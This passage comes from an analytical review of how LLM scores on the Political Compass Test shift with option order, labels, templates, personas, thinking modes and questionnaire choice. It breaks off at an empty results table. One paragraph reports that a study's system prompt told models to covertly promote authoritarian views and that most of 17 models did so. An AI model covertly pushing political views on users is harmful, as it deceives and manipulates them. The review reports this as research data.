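Both biases, like a change of template, mostly affect questions on which the model is close to a tie. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found this pattern in 1.35 million calls that asked ten commercial models about moral dilemmas with two possible courses of action. When a model clearly favoured one course, the format of the question hardly changed its choice.

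### What a fixed habit scores

How these biases change a model's coordinates depends on how the Political Compass Test scores agreement. Debevc and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model that always picks the first option, which is "strongly disagree" in the usual order. They put its score at about (0.0, +4.36), which is clearly authoritarian, even though its answers don't depend on the statements' content.

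The weights explain the size of the score. Giving the same answer to every statement cancels out on the economic axis, but on the social axis 12 statements point one way and 31 the other, which leaves a surplus of 19. An extreme answer lies on average 0.47/2, or about 0.235 points, from the middle of a social statement's range. The surplus therefore adds up to 19 × 0.235, or about 4.5 points, close to the published 4.36.

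The sign of the score is less certain, because constant disagreement scores as authoritarian only if agreement is the libertarian answer on the 31 statements. If agreement is the authoritarian answer, constant disagreement would score -4.36 instead. Anyone could settle this by giving the same answer to all 62 statements on the test's website.

Whichever sign is correct, putting "strongly agree" first reverses the score's sign. So under one of the two orders, a model that always picked the first option, whatever the statement, would score about -4.4 on the social axis, slightly more libertarian than the average of -4.19 that Rozado reported for 24 models. But its economic score would be zero, so always picking the first option can't explain Rozado's average of -3.69 on the economic axis.

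Real models are more likely to have a partial habit. Suppose a model picks the first option regardless of content on 20% of statements, spread evenly over the questionnaire, and would score -5 on both axes if it always answered by content. With the published sign, its social score is 0.8 × (-5) + 0.2 × 4.36, or about -3.1, in the usual order and about -4.9 in the reversed order. Its economic score is -4.0 in both orders.

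On the social axis, the habit creates a gap of 1.7 points between the orders. On the economic axis, it pulls the score a point towards the centre in both orders, so a researcher who compared only the two economic scores would conclude that the model had no position bias. In practice, the habit most affects statements on which the model is undecided. These may not divide evenly between left and right, so the economic score could also differ somewhat between the orders.

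The quadrant is harder to change. This model would have to answer more than half of the statements regardless of their content before its social score crossed zero. For a model with a social score of -2, the share is about 31%.

### The four-way permutation

To cancel both biases, Debevc and colleagues use four arrangements of the options and their labels. The table shows them with capital letters, but the study also used lower-case letters and numbers starting from 1 or 0. Each of the last three columns gives the answer a model would choose if it followed one habit regardless of the statement.

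| Arrangement | The list, from top to bottom | Always takes the first place | Always answers "A" | Always disagrees strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A strongly disagree, B disagree, C agree, D strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |
| Options reversed | A strongly agree, B agree, C disagree, D strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |
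| Labels reversed | D strongly disagree, C disagree, B agree, A strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |
| Both reversed | D strongly agree, C agree, B disagree, A strongly disagree | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree | Strongly disagree |

A model that always picks the first option listed disagrees strongly in two arrangements and agrees strongly in the other two. Its social scores are +4.36, -4.36, +4.36 and -4.36, which average zero. A model that always answers "A" scores +4.36, -4.36, -4.36 and +4.36, which also average zero. The scores also average zero if the model always picks any other position or letter.

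The first two arrangements would be enough to cancel either habit, since both habits switch from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" when the options reverse. The other two make it possible to tell the habits apart. If S, O, L and B are the scores in the four arrangements, in the order of the table, then

position effect = (S + L - O - B)/4

label effect = (S + B - O - L)/4

The position effect is 4.36 and the label effect is zero for the model that always picks the first option, and these values are swapped for the model that always answers "A". Debevc and colleagues treat the arrangement as a single factor with four settings, so the effect they report combines position bias and label bias.

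The cancellation works only on average. Each of their 300 configurations uses one arrangement, so any single score can still contain the full bias.

Averaging over the four arrangements doesn't correct for a model that always gives the same verbal answer. If it always disagrees strongly, its social score is +4.36 in all four. Debevc and colleagues acknowledge this, although they also write that a model away from the centre must be responding to the statements consistently. That claim is safer for the economic axis, where constant agreement gives a score of zero. After averaging, a clearly left-wing economic score can't come from always choosing the same position, letter or verbal answer, but a libertarian social score could still come from always giving the same verbal answer.

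Huang found a related bias in a current model, GPT-5.6 Luna, run without reasoning. The model appeared almost unbiased when Huang swapped "do you approve?" for "do you oppose?" in yes/no questions. But when Huang used neutral labels and varied the wording, the labels and their order independently, the model leaned towards the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible lean. The lean persisted with other pairs of labels. Reordering the answers can't remove such a lean, because it depends on what the answer means.

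### Why a score near zero doesn't show centrism

When scores are averaged over the arrangements, a model can land near (0, 0) for three reasons: it guesses, it picks options by their position or letter, or its answers express moderate views. A researcher could easily confuse these cases. Gemma 3 1B, for example, scored near the centre, but its answers were no more left-libertarian than a guesser's. Assigning it a role made no difference, and even an instruction to play an authoritarian right-winger didn't make its answers lean that way.

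Gemma 3 1B's strong answers also count against the idea that it holds moderate views. When it was given no role, its most probable answer was one of the two "strongly" options on 79% of economic statements and 78% of social ones. A moderate respondent would mostly choose the mild options. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to play a centrist, its share of strong answers fell from 61% to 21% on the economic axis and from 57% to 26% on the social axis.

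Debevc and colleagues give 50% as the chance level for strong answers. That is correct for a model that guesses at random, but not for one that chooses by position. Reversing a list of four options keeps the two strong ones at the ends, so a model that always chose the first option would give a strong answer every time. Gemma 3 1B's 79% could therefore come from a preference for the ends of the list or for the labels there. Similarly, a model that tended to choose the middle positions would look moderate in all four arrangements. Rotating the options, as in the radiator example, would put every answer in every position, but the scale would no longer run from one extreme to the other.

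Averaging the four scores can hide the difference between a moderate model and one that chooses options by their position or letter. The moderate model scores near zero on the social scale in every arrangement, while the other produces large social scores with opposite signs. A model that guesses would also score near zero if the researcher reads its label probabilities, so distinguishing it from a moderate model requires looking at the individual answers or assigning the model a role.

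### How large the effects are

Debevc and colleagues tested seven models above one billion parameters, and the arrangement of options and labels had a statistically significant effect on both axes in all of them. The largest p-value was 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, but in a sample this large even a small effect can produce a very low p-value. They describe the effect as smaller than that of instruction wording and that of language, which was often 0.5 to 0.8 points. For comparison, a model that took the first option regardless of content on 11% of statements would show an effect of about 0.5 points on the social axis. The kind of label also had a detectable effect on both axes in every model except Qwen 3 8B, whose social score showed no detectable effect.

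These effects are on scores, where opposite changes in individual answers partly cancel. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on pairs of statements from political science studies, presenting each pair in both orders. In two studies, 8.8% and 8.5% of the choices changed with the order, compared with 1.4% when the same request was repeated. Yet the scales built from the two orders correlated at 0.982. JEV chose the second statement slightly more often in one study and had almost no average lean in the other, although nearly the same share of its choices changed. Order can therefore change individual answers even when the average position effect is near zero.

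Larger models seem more stable, with exceptions. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* gave questions from a European values survey to more than thirty multilingual models, varying the answer order and labels, among other things. Larger models trained to follow instructions were more consistent overall, but robustness still varied greatly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* excluded four models from part of its analysis, including two recent Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, because they refused too often, gave unstable answers or changed their answers with the order of the options. Excluding such models is reasonable when comparing political positions, but it makes models in general look more stable than they are.

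*Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested the effect of order with value questions that don't divide neatly into left and right, such as whether to keep nuclear power. Each question puts two opposing positions on a five-point scale, with indifference in the middle, and the test presented the positions in both orders. A respondent with a settled view should support the same position either way. Large and small models often failed to do so, yet they rarely gave neutral answers. When they did take a side, the models agreed with one another remarkably closely.

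### Does an average over models hide opposite shifts?

In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) concluded that option order did not significantly affect their results. They gave 17 models 15 questionnaires on authoritarian attitudes and recorded how often each model gave the authoritarian answer. When they reversed the options, this rate rose by 0.03 on average, with a 95% interval from -0.06 to 0.13. If these figures are shares of answers, the average rise is three percentage points, but the interval extends to 13, so a noticeable effect is still possible.

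An average of 0.03 could also arise if some models moved up and others moved down. The correlation between the models' rates in the two orders, which was 0.93, limits how far this can have happened. If the rates have the same standard deviation σ in both orders, the standard deviation of the shifts is

σ × √(2 × (1 - 0.93)) = 0.37σ

If σ is 10 percentage points, individual shifts would have a standard deviation of 3.7 points. A model could then easily have moved five points in either direction, but a shift of twenty points would be very unlikely. Some of this movement is ordinary variation between runs, so the effect of order itself is probably smaller.

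In a second version, models wrote out their reasoning and other models rated the result. The average shift was again small (-0.03), but the correlation was only 0.73. Rating errors could explain much of that drop, because the raters recognised only 38% of the authoritarian responses in a hand-checked sample.

The questionnaires can also hide position bias. Einwiller and colleagues point out that the statements differ in polarity, so agreement is sometimes the authoritarian answer and sometimes the opposite. If the two kinds are equally common, a model that always takes the first option gives the authoritarian answer half the time, whichever order the options are in. Its economic score on the PCT would stay the same for the same reason. The PCT's social axis is unbalanced, with a split of 12 and 31, so the small effect in *AuAu* can't be assumed to hold there.

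Other experiments confirm that some models favour the first option and others the last. Under one set of labels, both Google models in Huang's study leaned towards the first option, while every sizable effect among the Claude models was towards the last. Claude Haiku 4.5, without reasoning, was 33 percentage points less likely to choose a course of action when the matching answer came first, though Huang flags this estimate because it rests on fewer usable answers than planned. Averaging the Google and Claude results would partly cancel these effects.

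The same model can also favour the first option in one answer format and the last in another. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely. It leaned towards the last option by 23.3 points in yes/no questions and by 12.9 points in a forced choice. Huang likewise found that changing the labels could reverse the direction of a model's lean.

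This variety makes it risky to generalise from earlier work. Huang cites Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024) among the studies showing that answers depend on wording, option order, labels and survey form. Einwiller and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Rupprecht and colleagues in which models clearly preferred the last option, a pattern known as recency bias. On a PCT with the usual order, the last option is "strongly agree", so recency bias would move the social score in the opposite direction from a preference for the first option. Correcting every model's scores for recency bias would make some of them less accurate.

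### Carry-over between statements

When a model answers the thirtieth statement in a conversation, its input also includes the first 29 statements and its replies to them. Any of this earlier text can change how likely it is to give each possible answer, an effect called carry-over.

Related questions show how this happens. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) includes one question on whether the respondent favours affirmative action for racial minorities and another on whether they favour it for women. A person who has just supported one programme may support the other to be consistent. A model can produce the same result because people who support the first programme usually support the second in the text it learned from.

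Carry-over can occur even between statements on unrelated topics. After ten answers of "2", another "2" may be a likely continuation of the text whatever the next statement claims. On the PCT, repeating the same verbal answer would mostly change the social score, because its effects on the economic score tend to cancel out.

Two experiments outside the PCT suggest that carry-over can be large. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Gemini played 1,144 survey respondents and answered a whole questionnaire about media use in a single call. The study repeated the questionnaire in its fixed order to measure ordinary variation, then shuffled the questions. In the fixed order, the share of "yes" answers to a question differed by at most 2.8 percentage points between any two runs. Shuffling changed the share by more than that for four of five questions. Average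 answers on the five-point scales rose by 0.05 to 0.30 points when those questions were no longer grouped together.

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) randomised whether models first answered a question about affordable housing nearby or one about housing farther away. The order changed the estimated effect of distance by 0.10 to 0.37 in all four models. Among people, the change was 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study did not directly test the difference between models and people, so it doesn't establish that models are more sensitive to question order than people.

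Carry-over can also make scores vary more between runs, because errors in different answers no longer cancel as well. With 18 equally weighted economic statements, if every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ in the same political direction, the variance of the score is multiplied by 1 + 17ρ. A correlation of 0.1 would raise the standard deviation by 64%, so the scatter of about 0.42 points between runs that Levy Yeyati and colleagues measured with separate calls would become about 0.7.

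If the statements always come in the same order, part of the carry-over from earlier statements to later answers is the same in every run, so repeating the test can't reveal it. Shuffling the statements, as Motoki and colleagues did, makes that part vary between runs, so it shows up as scatter and averages out over many runs. But 62 statements have about 10⁸⁵ possible orders, so averaging only a few shuffled runs leaves much of the scatter.

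Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that sending each statement in a separate call rules out priming (an earlier question influencing a later answer), attempts at consistency and fatigue. Debevc and colleagues' main test also gives each statement its own prompt, so carry-over between statements can't explain the prompt sensitivity they found. The method needs 62 calls instead of one, and it measures only how a model answers at the start of a conversation. Someone who discusses taxes, policing and religion in one long chat may get different answers from those that produced the score.

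## System prompts, framing text and reasoning before the answer

Even when a researcher sends each statement in a separate call, other text can come before it. The researcher may include a system prompt describing the model as an assistant, a notice that the statement is from a political test, or an instruction to answer as a Marxist or a banker. Only some of this text should change the score, so a two-point shift can be either a measurement error or a sign that the model followed its instructions.

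### Neutral context and assigned roles

One way to distinguish framing text from a political role is to ask whether the text changes whose opinion the model should report. A person with settled views would give the same answers after reading "Please answer quickly", so a stable score shouldn't change either. But if a model is told to "Answer as a socialist" and still gives its usual answers, it has ignored the instruction. Debevc and colleagues use this distinction in their analysis, counting differences between framing texts as noise and differences between political roles as signal.

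"You are a helpful assistant" is phrased as a role, but it names no opinions and describes what the company has already trained the model to be. By this test it is neutral, though it might still have an effect. When Einwiller and colleagues gave models realistic writing tasks, the replies showed submission to authority more often than aggression or conventionalism. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful assistants may be the reason. If so, reminding a model of that role could raise its social score slightly. Running the same configurations with and without the sentence would test this.

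A notice that the model is taking a political test is also neutral in content, but people might well answer more cautiously after reading one. Debevc and colleagues found that most runs moved slightly closer to the centre with such a notice. The effect was trivial or reversed for some combinations of model and role, particularly when the model played an authoritarian right-winger. They don't conclude that the notice makes a model more neutral, which seems right, because a score can move towards the centre without any answer changing sides. Changing a strong answer to a mild one on an average economic statement moves the score by about 0.2 points. In the chat version of their test, a line that discouraged the model from correcting the statements' premises raised the social score in all twelve model variants, by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

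A model assigned a nationality has to give someone else's opinions, even if the prompt names no ideology. Public opinion differs between countries, so the model's score should change, but only survey data from the country could show by how much. Translating a test is not supposed to change the answers, yet Helwe and colleagues found that language shifted models' scores more than nationality did. Debevc and colleagues did not vary nationality, but they propose combining each language with a stated country and comparing several countries that share a language. For example, testing a model in Spanish, first in a Mexican role and then in a Spanish one, would show how much of a shift comes from the country.

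A persona's work, interests or background can also shift a model's scores. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* had seven open models, all released before 2025, take the PCT as each of 200,000 synthetic people with short descriptions of this kind. Software sorted the descriptions into 15 themes. Business descriptions moved scores to the right on the economic axis, history descriptions moved them to the left, and descriptions about politics produced more scores at both extremes. The differences came mostly from a limited set of statements. For example, history personas agreed more than average with statements critical of treating drinking water and land as commodities, and business personas agreed less.

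These themes include more than professions. One description in the paper is of a history student interested in anarcho-syndicalism, which is itself a political cue. Still, a researcher who writes "you are a historian" hoping for more thoughtful answers may be unintentionally assigning a mild political role.

An argument in the prompt is harder to classify, because it doesn't change who is answering but does offer a reason to change position. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models about 24 mostly international disputes. They asked each question directly, then with an argument against the model's first answer, with arguments for both sides, in contrasting wording and, where a dispute had a local language, translated into it. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model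 and issue. Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral 7B on 19.

A change after a one-sided argument could be reasonable persuasion or mere compliance, while a change after balanced arguments is harder to defend. The count of 118 doesn't separate these cases. It also probably understates how consistent the models were, because some of the contrasting questions weren't true opposites. For example, Alali and colleagues paired a question about whether Palestinians are entitled to their land with one about whether Israelis are entitled to theirs, and a respondent can answer "yes" to both without contradiction.

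### How far political roles move the score

In Debevc and colleagues' main test, Gemma 3 12B's score on the economic axis moved from -2.73 to +6.94 in the role of a laissez-faire supporter and to -7.42 in the role of a Marxist. The two roles' scores were 14.4 points apart, which is most of the scale. The larger Gemma models' scores also varied less between configurations when the role was extreme, with a standard deviation as low as 0.49 points for the Marxist. Longer role descriptions moved larger models' scores further toward the extremes of the economic axis but made no difference for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

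The authoritarian-left role worked only on the economic axis. Models given this role chose left-wing answers to 74% of the economic statements but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. These figures exclude Gemma 3 1B, whose answers never depended on the role. Debevc and colleagues compare the 48% with the 50% expected from guessing and conclude that the role failed to move the social answers as intended.

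The role did have some effect compared with giving the models no role. In the published figures, the same seven models gave libertarian answers to an average of about 63% of social statements without a role and 52% with this one. The role therefore shifted about one social answer in ten to the authoritarian side, leaving the two sides nearly even.

The models can give authoritarian answers. When the same seven played right-wing authoritarians, they did so on about 67% of the social statements. Refusals don't explain the difference either, since a search of the chat version's authoritarian-left explanations on social statements found refusal phrases in only 0.04%. When Gemma 3 27B played a left-wing authoritarian, it rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality, and rejected "an eye for an eye" in favour of rehabilitation. A real left-wing authoritarian could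 plausibly do the same, so part of the failure may lie in how the PCT defines authoritarianism. Debevc and colleagues also consider scarce training examples and later training as explanations, but their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* tested political labels by adding "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each of its 200,000 descriptions. The table gives the average shift in compass points from the score without the label.

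| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | -1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | -0.74 | -0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | -0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | -1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | -1.02 | -1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | -0.90 | -1.89 |
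| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | -1.77 | -2.35 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model in the intended direction. The left-libertarian label mostly had a smaller effect, perhaps because the models started on that side. But it moved three of the four small models to the right on the economic axis, and Qwen 2.5 7B moved further right with this label than with the right-authoritarian one. This may be because small models respond more to the word "libertarian", which often refers to supporters of free markets, than to "left".

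### Where the political cue goes

Where a political cue appears in the prompt may also matter. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia et al., 2026) used 200 yes/no questions about economic and personal freedom instead of the PCT, and measured how much a model's answers differed between left-wing and right-wing cues. When the system prompt asked for a left or right position, most models, including GPT-4.1, hardly changed their answers. Adding positions on nine issues, such as gun control and healthcare, made little difference. Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were the main exceptions.

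The team then moved the cue to the user's message, as four example questions with left-wing or right-wing answers. More models shifted, mostly on economic questions, and the shift grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine. However, the cue's form had changed along with its position, so example answers might have worked just as well in the system prompt.

The example answers seem to have changed how most models responded to a form of question more than which ideology they expressed. When Bianchi and colleagues inverted the questions so that "yes" became the answer against freedom, most models shifted even more, but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models still moved as expected. The final experiment mixed both versions of the questions and used a partly different set of models. GPT-5 mini and nano moved on both axes in all six languages, while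 most of the others moved little, and Llama 3.3 70B barely moved in English.

System prompts can have large effects. Einwiller and colleagues used one that told models to promote authoritarian views covertly, and 15 of 17 models then agreed more with authoritarian statements. Most went from disagreeing on average to agreeing. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed slightly less, and YandexGPT 5 showed no detectable change. This instruction was much more forceful than a request for a left or right position, and the models were different, so the two studies don't contradict each other. To isolate the effect of placement, researchers would need to test the same words in both places.

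### Does a movable score rule out a default position?

Assigning Gemma 3 12B different roles can move its score anywhere from -7.42 to +6.94, but this doesn't show that it has no position of its own or that its default score of -2.73 is just one more role. A conservative voter could also fill in the questionnaire as a Marxist would and still have her own opinions. A default would be in doubt if text that assigned no role moved the score about as far, but in Debevc and colleagues' tests it did not. Language was among the strongest of the other influences, and it typically moved scores by less than a point.

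The wide range is better evidence that the answers depend on what the statements claim, because a model that always agreed, or always chose the same position in the list, would average about zero on the economic axis and could not reach both ends. Debevc and colleagues reasonably caution that the model may be using learned associations between the words of the role and the words of the statement, without representing ideology as a person does.

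The reverse inference is weaker, because a model whose score doesn't change may be ignoring the statements, as Gemma 3 1B seems to do, or refusing to play the role. Einwiller and colleagues attribute Claude Haiku 4.5's result to outright refusal.

There is also some evidence that the default lean persists under other roles. When Gemma 3 27B was given a centrist role, it chose milder answers but mostly stayed on the same side. Its answers were left-libertarian on 64% of economic and 71% of social statements, compared with 71% and 70% without a role. Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models in effect treat their default stance as centrist. Alternatively, the lean may persist even when a model is told to be moderate.

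Similarly, all seven models in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* remained mostly left-libertarian across the 200,000 descriptions when no label was added. Each model's positions were on average between 0.8 and 1.6 points from its mean, although the outliers were spread over 14% to 49% of the compass. This is weaker support than the number of descriptions suggests, because some of the descriptions lean left, such as one of a community organisation that wants to challenge water privatisation.

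A model can have a default position and still be steerable, but steerability limits what the default can predict. If a company writes a persona into its system prompt, its chatbot may answer quite differently from the same model without a persona.

### Scores from models that would rather not answer

Telling a model to choose an option can also affect whether it gives answers that can be scored. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the statements and the four options without telling them to pick one. The two versions of Mistral 7B gave a usable answer to 76% and 71% of the statements, and Llama 2 7B to 6.5%. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion and 63 argued both sides, but only six refused to answer.

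Telling the models to choose raised the response rate to at least 81% for both versions of GPT-3.5 and to 100% for the older Mistral, but hardly changed it for GPT-4. The Llama 2 models complied with a plain instruction but stopped answering when the prompt threatened bad consequences. Companies have since replaced these models, but the problem applies to any model that skips statements.

Mistral answered 76% of the 62 statements, leaving 15 unanswered. If four of those were economic, filling them all with mild right-wing answers instead of mild left-wing ones would move the economic score by 2.8 points. Leaving out the unanswered statements would base the result only on those where the model took a side. Forcing an answer fills the gaps with answers the model would not otherwise have given.

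### Reasoning before the answer

When researchers read the label probabilities directly, the model can't reason through the statement in writing before it answers. Many newer models can write out their reasoning first, and that text then influences the answer. Debevc and colleagues tested this in the chat version of their test with Qwen 3, which can run with its thinking mode on or off. They compared the two modes at four model sizes, each without a role and with five different roles, for a total of 24 pairs.

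For each pair, they measured the area of an ellipse that summarised how widely the scores spread across configurations. The area was smaller with thinking in all 24 pairs, and typically about half as large (median ratio 0.51). The spread shrank more on the social axis, where the median standard deviation ratio was 0.56, than on the economic axis, where it was 0.85 and the spread shrank in only 16 pairs.

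Reasoning through a statement may make the answer depend less on how the prompt presents it. But the two modes also differed in temperature, maximum length and limits on which tokens the model could choose, so thinking may account for only part of the effect of switching between them.

With thinking, the economic score was also 0.33 points further left on average (95% interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social score fell by 0.20 points, but this shift was uncertain, and Qwen 3 8B's score moved in the opposite direction from those of the other three sizes. The economic shift is less than half the effect of one mild reversal on an economic statement, but averaging over more configurations would not remove it, because the scores in the two modes center on different values.

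Thinking may widen the gap between written answers and direct scoring, which uses label probabilities alone. With thinking, written answers scored 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than direct scoring. Without thinking, the differences were 0.65 and 0.72 points, and neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. By these figures, thinking moved the economic score left by about 1.3 points, nearly four times the estimate from the larger comparison. But they come from only 12 matching configurations per model, and the two estimates differ so much that the leftward direction is better supported than the size. A ranking that compares some models with thinking on and others with it off could partly reflect that setting.

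## What the instability implies for published left-libertarian results

The claim that chatbots are left-libertarian was first made about one chatbot. The literature review by Röttger and colleagues covers the 12 articles that had given the PCT to a language model by February 12, 2024, the earliest from January 2023. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, but only five also tested other models, and only three included an open-weight model.

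### What the early studies measured

Ten of the 12 articles used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers. Eight did not report their generation settings. According to the review, six of these eight very likely left the temperature at a default above zero and ran each prompt once, so their coordinates come from single runs and could vary by an unknown amount if the test were repeated. Only Hartmann et al., Motoki et al. and Feng et al. tested robustness in some way beyond repeating a prompt.

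There were also fewer independent measurements than articles. Two articles reused coordinates that Rozado had published. In a third, GPT-3.5 declined to express opinions, and a fourth used a Bangla translation. The other eight each report a position for GPT-3.5, and the review gives these positions to about the nearest point. On the economic axis they range from -7 (Hartmann and colleagues) to 0 (Feng and colleagues), with a mean of -4.4 and a standard deviation of 2.1. On the social axis they range only from -6 to -4, with a mean of -5.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8.

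The eight economic scores therefore vary as much as those of a respondent who guesses, which have a standard deviation of 2.0. But the average of eight guessing runs would typically lie about 0.7 points from zero, and the published average is six times as far from zero. Most of the studies placed GPT-3.5 on the economic left, though at different coordinates.

Some of the scatter reflects differences between the versions of GPT-3.5 that the teams used, rather than measurement error. Feng and colleagues also classified free replies instead of forcing a choice, and without their result the economic standard deviation falls to 1.3. The Bangla study is a clearer exception, since it put a version of GPT-3.5 at about (2, 3), which is right-wing and authoritarian.

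### What agreement between tests adds

Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* was the most recent of the 12 articles and had the broadest selection of models, with 24 from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. He used repeated runs and several political tests, including the IDRlabs political coordinates test. For the PCT, he drew the text before each question from 18 options and the text after it from 28, for 504 possible templates. If he drew a new pair for every statement, much of the template's effect would cancel within a single run, because a phrase that pushed one answer to the left would not carry over to the next statement.

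When a model gave no usable answer in ten attempts, Rozado picked an answer at random. This tends to shrink the lean he measured, because random answers average zero. A model that would otherwise score -5 but needed random answers for 20% of the statements would score about -4.

A model's lean on one questionnaire could come from the questionnaire's choice of statements or its scoring weights. If a second test with different statements and weights shows the same lean, those explanations become less likely. Agreement does less to rule out faults that both tests share, such as a forced choice or a lack of scientific validation. On validation, Röttger and colleagues point out that IDRlabs lists its political coordinates test alongside one that tells people which Greek god they resemble.

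To measure how far such tests agree, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models the PCT and two other online questionnaires, SapplyValues (46 items) and 8Values (70 items), ten times each. Across the models, the PCT's economic score correlated at 0.92 with that of 8Values and at 0.91 with that of SapplyValues. The economic half of the finding therefore doesn't depend on the PCT's particular statements.

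The social half is harder to interpret because the PCT's social score had almost no correlation (0.03) with the SapplyValues score for attitudes to authority, but a correlation of 0.72 with its score for cultural progressivism. The paper also gives the second correlation as -0.64 before reversing the scale. Reversing a scale changes only the sign, so one of the two figures must be wrong or come from different data. Either figure suggests that a "libertarian" model has progressive views on matters such as sex and religion, but doesn't necessarily oppose state power.

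Correlations also don't show where the centre is. Two tests could rank 26 models identically even if one placed them all on the left and the other all on the right. On the PCT, Sakhawat and colleagues found 96.3% of models in the left-libertarian quadrant. That percentage fits 26 of 27 models but no whole number out of 26, though there were hardly any exceptions whichever total is correct.

### The argument from instability

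The case against reading a political disposition into these scores has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If a model has a political disposition, its score should survive changes that keep the meaning of the questions.
2. The scores don't survive such changes.
3. So the scores don't show a political disposition.

Röttger and colleagues supply much of the evidence for the second premise but do not draw the conclusion. They recommend "local" claims, limited to the setting of a particular evaluation, over "global" claims about a model's values. They also think training a model towards particular preferences gives it default positions, which an evaluation could in principle identify.

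Whether the first premise is true depends on whether a model's exact coordinates must stay the same when the test is reworded or rerun, or only its side of the axis. If the exact coordinates must stay the same, hardly any person has a political disposition either, since people's survey answers change with the wording and from one interview to the next. The premise is much more reasonable if only the side must stay the same. Someone who votes for left-wing parties in eight elections out of ten has a left-wing disposition, even though no single vote is certain.

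*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition from political science, in which an ideology is a stable set of connected ideas. By that standard, a model that argues for both sides has no ideology, and an average left of zero does not establish one unless the individual answers also fit together. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* treats a score as produced jointly by the model and the prompt, rather than as a fixed property of the model. These views conflict less than they seem to, because if a model answers on the left under nearly every prompt that assigns it no role, that regularity is a fact about the model even though the prompt is part of each result.

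The second premise holds for a model's coordinates but mostly not for its quadrant. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten templates, and both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that 14 of 15 combinations of model and language stayed there. Most exceptions are older models tested in languages other than English, such as GPT-3.5 in French and in Bangla, or very small models whose answers barely depend on the test's statements.

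Sakhawat and colleagues provide the best evidence on newer models. They gave seven such models the questionnaire with ten opening questions derived from those of Röttger and colleagues. Differences between models explained 96.9% of the variance in economic scores and 94.8% in social scores, while the opening question explained 0.5% and 0.6%, respectively.

These percentages depend on which models the team chose. Adding one very right-wing model would shrink the prompt's share without making any model steadier. If the seven models' average economic scores had a standard deviation of 1.74, as Rozado's 24 did, the 3.1% of variance that differences between models don't explain would correspond roughly to a standard deviation of 1.74 × √(0.031/0.969), or about 0.3 points. This includes the effect of the opening question, each model's own reaction to it, and random variation between runs. Röttger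 and colleagues put similar questions to two models in January 2024, and changing the question alone probably produced a standard deviation of 0.55 to 1 point. Newer models may be steadier, but the comparison depends on the assumed spread. It also covers only the opening question, because the team kept the original statements, arguing that a paraphrased test needs new validation.

GPT-5.2 is the newest commercial model in the study by Levy Yeyati and colleagues. Across the official English, Spanish and French questionnaires, it scored between -5.71 and -7.43 on the economic axis and between -6.09 and -6.92 on the social axis. Its scores stayed in nearly the same range with the alternative translations. Even the largest shift from rewording, 2.5 points, would leave its English economic score at -3.2. OpenAI has released newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, which Huang tested on moral dilemmas.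 GPT-5.2's result is a reason to expect these models to fall in the same quadrant, but it doesn't establish how steady their scores are.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Instability shows that a score is noisy, but the average of noisy scores can still be well away from zero. To tell whether that average means anything, we need to know what a model without a political disposition would score.

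### Statement by statement

Models that guess, or that choose by position or label, average zero on both axes across the four arrangements that Debevc and colleagues used. This is the starting point for defending the left-libertarian finding, because a model that stays away from the centre must then be responding to the statements. But most early studies used a single arrangement, so the defence doesn't automatically cover them.

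It also doesn't cover the social score of a model that tends to give the same verbal answer whatever the statement. Debevc and colleagues put constant strong disagreement on the authoritarian side, but the statements themselves suggest it should fall on the libertarian side. Agreement sounds authoritarian for a large majority of the social statements, such as those supporting the death penalty, spanking and obedience to superiors, and libertarian for far fewer, such as "all authority should be questioned". If that reading is right, a habit of disagreeing could account for part of the libertarian result in any study that didn't check for it.

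Directional agreement, the share of a model's most probable answers that fall on the left or on the libertarian side, avoids this problem. Debevc and colleagues balance the social statements so that guessing, choosing by position and always disagreeing all give 0.50. These are the results when the models had no assigned role:

| Model | Economic: share of left answers | Social: share of libertarian answers |
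|---|---|---|
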